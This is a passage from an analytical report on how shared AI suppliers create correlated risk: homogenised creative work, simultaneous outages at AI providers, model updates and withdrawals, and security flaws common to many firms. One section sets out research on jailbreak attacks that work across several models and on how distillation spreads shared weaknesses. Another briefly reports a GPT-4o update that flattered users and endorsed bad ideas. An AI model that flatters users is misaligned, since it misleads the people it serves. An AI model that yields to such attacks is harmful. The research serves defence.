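| Biased adviser | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased adviser made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their combined forecast, as the formula predicts when people share a flawed source. The good adviser improved both the individual and combined forecasts. But only five questions remained for this comparison, and the researchers chose it after seeing the data, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

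### Stories and ideas

Creative tasks provide stronger evidence of convergence. In *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2023) let some writers get story ideas from a language model. These writers produced stories that were more creative than those of unaided writers, but also more alike. In an experiment that Hatmi describes, participants had to invent a toy, and nine of those who used ChatGPT called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were distinct from the rest, compared with all of the ideas produced without it.

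Hatmi also cites a meta-analysis of "379 experimental conditions", in which AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 and reduced collective diversity by 0.86. Both numbers come from *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), but that study combines 127 results from 28 studies, not 379. A hundred of those results compare people against AI working alone. The 0.27 is based on another 21, and the 0.86 on the remaining six, which come from four studies with 1,017 participants.

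Each number is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.27 means the average person with AI does better than about 61% of people without it, and −0.86 means an average piece of work made with AI is less distinctive than about 81% of the work made without it. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.02 to 0.53 for performance and −1.33 to −0.40 for diversity. Leaving out one unusual result shrinks the loss of diversity to 0.66. The two numbers measure different things in mostly different experiments, so the three-to-one ratio Hatmi draws from them doesn't give the diversity lost for each unit of performance gained.

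A newer meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a much smaller effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same evidence, puts the average loss of diversity at 0.33. Interpreted as before, this means that an average piece of work made with AI is less distinctive than about 63% of the work made without it. The newer figure deserves more confidence because it is based on ten times as many results. Convergence was stronger when the task narrowed the range of suitable ideas than when almost any answer would do.

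### Programmers, scientists and pathologists

People can produce similar work without thinking alike. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs contain a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of programs with a seed that used 42 rose from a little over 40% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% by May 2026.

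Burtch then masked the seeds and compared whole programs within each contest, using one measure of the code's literal text and another based on embeddings designed to capture what the code was meant to do. After ChatGPT's release, the texts became steadily more alike, but the approaches showed no significant change. Variable names and the routines for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. The same pattern appeared among people who had already competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners can't explain it.

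The contestants' approaches may still have converged a little. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were slightly more alike, though the increase was only about half as large as it was for wording. Contests with more uniform programs also had larger drops in score when Kaggle moved from the public test data to the hidden data that decides the result. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if many contestants had tuned their programs to the same peculiarities of the public data.

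The evidence from science is about which subjects researchers choose to study. A study of 67.9 million papers published between 1980 and 2024, summarised in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), found that scientists who used AI published 67% more papers and received about three times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, and papers that cited the same work cited one another 24% less often. Most of that period came before chatbots, and the study counted older methods that need large datasets as AI. Scientists may have moved towards subjects with plenty of data, which is different from accepting the same model's opinion.

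Medical experts agree more often when they use AI, but this can simply mean that they make fewer mistakes, as it can with models. Suppose two pathologists sort samples into two equally common types, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.36. If each becomes right 90% of the time, still independently, kappa rises to 0.64. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI raised pathologists' kappa from 0.55 to 0.76, and from 0.37 to 0.62 for samples examined during surgery. Their accuracy also rose. *iSight* (2026) reports a smaller increase in kappa among eight pathologists, from 0.63 to 0.70, and their accuracy improved too. Researchers would need to count shared mistakes with and without AI to learn whether the remaining errors also coincide.

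### Where convergence appears

Most of these results fit Burtch's explanation that people's work converges in the choices they leave to the model and stays varied in the choices they make themselves. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm without mentioning the random seed, so the model fills in 42. Someone who asks ChatGPT to invent a toy leaves the idea itself to the model. How much the same person leaves to the model can vary with what she cares about. For example, a programmer who only wants a bug fixed may let the model choose the whole method.

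Rewards probably matter as well. Kaggle and Metaculus score people against a known result, which gives them a reason to improve on a common answer, whereas participants in a writing experiment lose nothing if their stories resemble a stranger's. This remains a conjecture because nobody has varied the rewards while holding the task and the model fixed. Expertise is a less convincing explanation. In the six results on diversity that Holzner and colleagues combined, diversity fell more in academic samples than among laypeople, though six results are too few to settle the question.

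Giving AI more of the work doesn't always make the work more uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two AI agents 20 times each on a question about immigration that 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. One agent's methods were as varied as the human teams', and the other produced nearly three times as many analyses. But both agents departed from the researchers in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into a single measure of support for social policy.

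## Outages, updates and withdrawals at shared suppliers

People who use a model for part of their work also depend on a company to keep that model running. If the company has an outage, changes the model or stops offering it, this affects all its customers at once, however differently they use it. Outages are the easiest of these events to study, because each has a start and an end and usually leaves a public record.

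### Three services fail on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some of their users. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the companies behind them, compete with one another. Outages are common, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* together give this sequence, in Pacific time:

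| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |

OpenAI said that a routing error kept some users from reaching ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and that it applied a fix at 8:17. But the incident on its status page lasted 1 hour 57 minutes from 7:58, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), so errors continued or returned after the fix.

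After an outage, SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It did not name the partners, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic leases roughly 325,000 chips from SpaceXAI for $1.25 billion a month, and Google has contracted for about 110,000 more, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

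杨 gave the fullest explanation of the Memphis failure a week later in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that draws on reporting by The Information. Construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line. SpaceX, the parent company, said the failure had also affected tenants such as Anthropic and Google. The company's first two data centres had opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud providers install, so one failed component could stop a whole cluster of computers.

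Grok and Claude therefore probably failed for the same reason, although the evidence that Claude was affected is second-hand. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside cause when WIRED asked that day. If Memphis was the cause, a business that kept Grok as a backup for Claude depended on one company's power supply for both products.

No shared cause has been established for OpenAI's failure. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time. The most obvious shared suppliers are therefore unlikely causes, but a less visible one remains possible. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

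ITPro raised another possibility, that people who couldn't use Grok or Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The outage would then have spread through customers, and the timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's. A partial precedent is the morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity was over capacity after a surge of requests. But a routing error can overload servers without any extra visitors. In an earlier outage, OpenAI accidentally sent too much of its traffic to a small part of its capacity, which disrupted ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. Counts of the requests that reached OpenAI on 3 September would help settle the question.

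The cause made little difference to customers that morning. Duke University's technology office logged failures of both Claude and OpenAI's services, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). The office declared the OpenAI problem over at 11:33 Pacific time, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI did.

### Outages with a known common cause

Suppliers have described in detail the common causes of three earlier failures. The first came from CrowdStrike, whose security software monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a routine configuration file to Windows machines around the world. The file made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20. Because the software runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the entire computer, often again each time it restarted.

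CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some customers needed days to recover. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, banks, broadcasters, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, based on scans of their internet-facing services. Using two cloud providers would not have protected a hospital, because the shared software ran on the hospital's own computers.

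The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began late on 19 October 2025 in its Northern Virginia region. Two automated programs were updating the internet addresses of a database service at the same time. One was delayed and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses, so software that needed the database could no longer find it.

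Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers also relied on the database and had built up a backlog. Full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours. The outage disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority, payment apps, the messaging service Signal, games and Perplexity. Many of these organisations had no dealings with one another, and some were far from Virginia.

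Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks, failed on 18 November 2025. Its engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate entries and doubled the size of a file that helps identify automated visitors. Cloudflare copies this file to all its servers every few minutes, and the program that reads it crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was normal after nearly six. The social network X, online shops, a public transport agency, ChatGPT and Claude all had problems. This is a firmer case of a shared cause at OpenAI and Anthropic than the one in September 2026. The failure stopped users from reaching the companies' models but did not involve the models themselves.

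Each of these failures began with a routine change or automatic update, rather than an attack or a hardware fault, and the mistake spread to many customers before anyone noticed it. The length of the disruption depended on how easily the supplier could deliver a fix. Cloudflare could replace its bad file centrally, but CrowdStrike's correction couldn't reach computers that would not start.

OpenAI's incident reports from July 2026 show that both outside suppliers and a company's own changes can cause disruptions. On 23 July, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services for much of a nearly seven-hour period (OpenAI, 2026). After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of failures. Two days later, OpenAI's own incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and its service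 for software developers twice, for 51 and 34 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

### What a backup supplier is worth

Suppose a business uses one AI service that is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. It adds a second service that is down equally often and can take over immediately. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each service's downtime comes from a layer they share, such as a data centre or a network company. That layer takes both services down for 8.8 hours a year, and their separate failures overlap for about another 8 minutes. The total is about nine hours, some 40 times the figure for independent services. The second service is still worth having, since it saves 35 hours of downtime a year, but a buyer who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the joint downtime.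 Even a shared layer that is down only 0.01% of the time raises the joint downtime from 13 minutes to about an hour.

The correlation between the two services' failures in this example is only about 0.2. As with the hospital and the bank, the link would not show up in either service's own record. To find it, a customer would have to know what both suppliers depend on, which is one argument for oversight of critical suppliers.

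The real figures are close to those in the example. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists the companies' own 90-day uptime figures as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September, OpenAI's 34-minute routing error happened entirely while Claude was also having problems, which is as much overlap as chance would produce in three years. This comparison exaggerates how surprising the overlap was, because only some users lost access and uptime figures may give partial failures less weight than full ones. Nobody would have made the comparison, either, if the two services hadn't just failed together.

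The example also assumes that the backup has enough capacity for the users who switch to it and does the job equally well. Another model may respond differently to instructions that a business has spent months refining for its usual one.

### Whether rivals' outages coincide beyond chance

Checking whether outages at competing companies are linked requires months of incident records, because a single morning can't show it. IsDown, a company that sells outage monitoring, compiles such records in its *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic reported 24 incidents lasting about 88.8 hours in total, and OpenAI reported 14 lasting about 44.8 hours. These totals are much larger than the downtime figures above because most of the incidents were minor, such as a raised error rate in one model.

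If the incidents were independent and equally likely at any time in the month's 744 hours, both companies would have had an incident open at the same time for about 5.3 hours (88.8 × 44.8 / 744), and about three pairs of incidents would have overlapped. Overlapping entries on the two companies' status pages are therefore unremarkable. A third company, xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, reported no incidents that month, so it had no reported overlap with either.

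However, incidents are more likely at some times than at others. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, found strong weekly and monthly cycles in failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. If every incident in January had fallen within the same twelve busy hours on weekdays, the expected overlap would have risen from 5.3 hours to about 15, even though neither company's failures affected the other's. A researcher who ignored the working week could mistake the extra overlap for evidence of a shared supplier.

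Demand may also affect when outages occur. Ookla, which collects users' reports of outages, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. The total across four large AI services rose from six such days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude's 39 days clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, as ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports, and reports about Copilot clustered on weekdays. The method probably exaggerates problems at fast-growing services, because more users file more reports even if each user is just as likely to have a problem as before.

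No published study seems to have compared rivals' joint downtime with what chance and these rhythms would produce. Such a study could compare incidents at the same hour of the week and exclude days with large model releases, and it would need to weight incidents by the number of users affected. For now, the evidence that rivals' outages are linked comes from individual events with a known cause, such as Cloudflare's failure.

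### Market shares and the difficulty of leaving

The larger a supplier's market share, the more customers one failure can affect. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which may have biased its estimates, and shares of this market can change substantially within a year.

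On these estimates, two dollars picked at random from business spending on models would both go to the same one of the three companies about 28% of the time. The figure for cloud spending is 14%. Spending is more concentrated at the model level, but a cloud failure may reach further because so much software besides AI depends on the cloud. These shares measure spending, not numbers of customers, so a few very large buyers can account for much of a supplier's share.

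Customers rarely leave their cloud provider. In an investigation completed in 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% switch each year, partly because of technical differences between the clouds and the fees providers charge for moving data out. Customers switch model suppliers somewhat more readily. In a Menlo survey published in mid-2025, 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had made no change.

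Market shares have nonetheless shifted a lot. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. This is probably because spending grew very quickly, so new customers and new projects could change the shares while existing software stayed with its supplier. A supplier can therefore lose its lead without its older customers becoming any less dependent on it.

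A customer who could switch suppliers within a month is still exposed to an outage that lasts a morning. To protect against outages, the customer must have already built and tested a connection to a second supplier. For a price rise or a model's retirement, the customer needs only enough notice to switch.

### Changes without an outage

A supplier can also change a model's behaviour while the service stays online. For the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave GPT-4 a set of prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March 2023 version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that neither version could really tell primes from composites, because the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number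 composite. The model's usual answer had changed, rather than its ability, but such a change can still break software that a customer has built around the older version.

Suppliers sometimes release changes before they understand the effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. A status page would not have shown an outage during those days, even though the same change in behaviour affected millions of conversations.

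Faults in the computers that run a model can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. For customers using the same model through Amazon's cloud, this bug affected at most 0.18% of requests, so where a customer buys a model can matter as much as which model they choose.

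Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, knew within minutes that something was wrong. A fall in quality can affect many organisations for weeks before anyone connects their complaints. During that time they may act on the bad answers, and a backup supplier won't protect them because they don't know they have a reason to switch.

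Developers can partly protect themselves by requesting a fixed version of a model, which the supplier promises not to alter. This guards against deliberate updates but not against server bugs, and it lasts only until the supplier retires that version. All the customers still using it must then test their software on the replacement and switch by the same date, and any flaws in the replacement affect all of them at once.

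Customers get varying amounts of notice before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days for its publicly released models. Willison quotes a developer who had just moved a project to Grok 4.1 Fast when SpaceXAI gave less than two weeks' notice that it was disabling the model. SpaceXAI had recently agreed to lease its first Memphis data centre to Anthropic, and Willison wondered whether the retired models had been running there. If so, SpaceXAI's customers would have lost a model because another supplier gained computing power, but this remains a guess.

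### When a supplier or a government withdraws access

Suppliers sometimes cut off a particular customer. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that makes software for programmers, less than five days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. Windsurf's customers found Claude harder to use in the product they had paid for.

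A model developer can depend on its own suppliers in the same way. To meet its growing need for computing power, Anthropic leases some capacity from a rival, SpaceXAI (Fortune, *Big tech will spend nearly 700 billion on AI this year*, 2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lease can end on 90 days' notice and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company might need the capacity back. Losing it wouldn't necessarily stop Claude, since Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, but it could mean slower service or tighter limits for every Claude customer at the same time.

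Governments can withdraw a model from a whole country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the block to measure dependence on ChatGPT by comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. It found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose.

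Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and found a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that losing access caused a short disruption that many people could work around. They are weak evidence for what a similar ban would do today, since ChatGPT was four months old at the time and few companies had built it into their systems.

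A government can also order all its agencies to stop using a supplier. In February 2026, after a dispute over the military's use of Claude, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to phase the products out. A federal judge blocked the order in March. If it had stood, agencies with different tasks would have had to replace the same supplier on the same timetable, even though the service was working normally.

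### Models that customers run themselves

A business can avoid many of these risks by downloading a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, and running the model on its own computers. Many American companies now do this with Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report on the trend by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The report found that both startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at their tasks. Its examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

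Once a company has its own copy of a model, an outage at the developer doesn't affect it. The developer also can't alter or retire the copy, or end the company's use of it by closing an account. But if the company runs the model on computers rented from a cloud provider, it is still exposed to failures there. The maker of Cursor, for example, trains on rented computers in Memphis, according to Measured AI.

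A company that downloads a model also gets any faults in its weights. If the model tends to drop negations from medical histories, every exact copy will too. Customising a copy may remove some of these faults, but others can survive, and an inventory of suppliers' contracts would not show which companies share them.

Faults take longer to fix in models that users have downloaded. A developer can correct a model it hosts for all its customers at once, but users who have downloaded a model have to install the corrected version themselves. If 30% of those still on the faulty version updated each month, about a quarter of the original users would still be running it after four months. Slow updating helps when the new version is the faulty one, because companies that haven't yet updated can learn from the problems of those that have.

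The House chairs regard the spread of Chinese models as a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative. After such a ban, a company's own copy would still run, but the company could no longer use it for the barred work. Federal contractors using the models would all need replacements at the same time, even if they were in unrelated trades.

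## Security flaws that many sectors share at once

The faults and outages described so far were mostly accidents. An attacker looks for faults deliberately and can use the same one against every organisation that has it. Correlation changes how accidental failures bunch together but not how many to expect. It can also increase the expected number of failures caused by attacks, because it makes more attacks worth developing. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and yields $20,000 per victim. If ten firms have ten different systems, the attacker loses money on each of them. If they share one system, a single attack yields $200,000 and is worth developing. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in a note for the International Monetary Fund that AI endangers financial stability mainly by spreading risks faster and more widely across common technologies, and less by creating new types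 of cyberattack.

Organisations can come to share a security flaw in three ways. They may use AI models with the same weakness, run code in which AI made the same mistake, or depend on older software whose flaws a new AI model can suddenly find.

### Attacks that work on several models

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack is an input that gets around this training. Models trained on similar data with similar methods fail on some of the same inputs, so some attacks work on all of them.

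Distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can increase the number of flaws that models share, because the student may copy the teacher's mistakes. Two companies that never deal with each other may sell models with the same weakness because both trained on outputs from a third company's model. Removing bad examples from the training data may not prevent this, since a student can pick up traits of its teacher that are not visible in the data.

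Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of how far a group of models shares its weaknesses. Researchers usually report how often they can break each model separately, or how many models a single attack breaks. Neither figure is enough. If the best single attack breaks five models out of ten, the other five might all fall to a second attack, or each might need its own. The new measure is

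Systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the models / number of models

If the aim is to break all ten models, the measure is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A low value means that a few attacks are enough to break the whole group.

Finding the exact smallest set of attacks is too hard, so the researchers look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, then repeat the search on the models it didn't break. This can overstate the number of attacks needed. With eight models, the result could be up to about three times the true minimum, even if every step found the best attack available.

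The first tests of the measure used small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Breaking a group of programs took more attacks when their designs and training were more varied. After 20 varied programs were all trained further on one teacher's labels, it took fewer attacks to break 85% of them, although each program on its own was about as hard to break as before.

For language models, they used 100 harmful requests and counted the attacks needed to make every model in a group comply:

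| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The number fell at every step, though by very different amounts, and neither teacher was consistently worse. Part of the fall may not come from sharing a teacher, because further training often weakens a model's refusals whatever the data, and it takes fewer attacks to break weaker models. In a third group of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15% and the models' individual robustness by 5.3%, so individual weakening probably explains only some of the change. A firmer test would be to train each model in a group on a different teacher's outputs and see whether the number falls as far.

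The attacker in these tests had full access to the models, so the results apply most directly to models that anyone can download. The tests concerned harmful requests, so they don't establish whether the same overlap would let one attack extract records from both a hospital's tool and a bank's. That also depends on the software around the model.

### The same mistakes in different firms' code

Firms whose products contain no AI may still have used AI to write them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. The models predate today's coding agents, so the 62% figure is probably out of date, but the similarity between models is more relevant here.

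Two 2026 experiments measured more precisely whether AI-written programs fail together, although they tested the programs' correctness, not their security. Both build on a 1986 study by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

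*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the study with AI in place of the students. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, made 69 attempts to write it across three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a preliminary test were then run on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

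Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for some triangles is larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong evidence that voting is useful. But most of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for 218 of the original 387. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that several programs shared. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419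 inputs. If so, a program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, and a random group of three has a 31% chance of containing at least two, enough to carry the vote.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 12 models 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that reliability would then have reached roughly 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

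Changing the model helped much more than changing the language, and changing the instructions hardly helped. Pairing an OpenAI model with a Google one worked best, achieving 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But no combination of models did better than the strongest model alone. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found for exam answers. The weaker models tended to make the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, while the best models avoided them.

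The objection about hard exam questions applies here too, since almost any programmer would mishandle some inputs. The students' programs in 1986 also failed together, and neither experiment shows that AI-written programs are more alike than human ones. The greater difference may be scale, because each student wrote one program, whereas one model can write code for thousands of firms and may repeat the same mistake in many of them.

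When one model writes code and a second reviews it, the reviewer catches fewer mistakes than its average performance suggests. Suppose half of a firm's programs are routine and half are difficult. The first model leaves a flaw in 2% of the routine programs and 18% of the difficult ones, and the second misses 10% of the flaws in routine programs and 50% in difficult ones. The first model's average flaw rate is therefore 10% and the second's average miss rate is 30%. If the two rates were independent, 3% of programs would be released with a flaw. The actual figure is 4.6%, because both models do worse on the difficult programs. In Ghanem's general formula, the share of programs released with a flaw is the product of the two average rates plus their covariance. He hypothesizes that the covariance is larger when both models are trained on similar data, but this has yet to be tested. Conventional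 analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't have the models' blind spots, at least for the kinds of flaw they cover.

### A new model finds old flaws

Most software contains components that many other products also use. One of them, the encryption library wolfSSL, runs on billions of devices. A flaw in such a component may be harmless for years because nobody knows about it. When a new AI model is much better at finding and exploiting flaws, everyone who depends on the component becomes less safe at the same time, including organisations that use no AI and have not changed their systems.

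Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 partners, many of which maintain software that others rely on, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A flaw in wolfSSL, since repaired, would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

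It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to use it in an attack. On about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a marked improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

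The evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than earlier models is mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

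For users of shared software, the repairs matter more than the discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that it has reported to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the count in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated it in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
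| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. The share repaired has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog has tripled. The true backlog is smaller than the table shows. More than half of the reports were sent without independent review and may include false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every repair.

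If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers' models could be expected to reach its level around November 2026. By then, maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, so on these figures the head start was too short to repair them all.

### Who gets the tools first

In November 2026, the European Central Bank concluded in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* that AI could give attackers an advantage over banks by making attacks cheaper and faster while the cost of protection rises, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Even well-protected banks face risks from unequal access to the best models and from their dependence on outside providers.

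Unequal access was already a practical problem. The ECB called the banks it supervises to an urgent meeting about Mythos Preview and encouraged American banks with access to share their findings with European banks that had none, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. Shared software makes this inequality less serious, since a bank in Madrid gets the repaired version of Firefox whether or not it had early access. Early access matters most for software that a bank wrote itself, because nobody else will check it.

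### Shared exposure and shared repair

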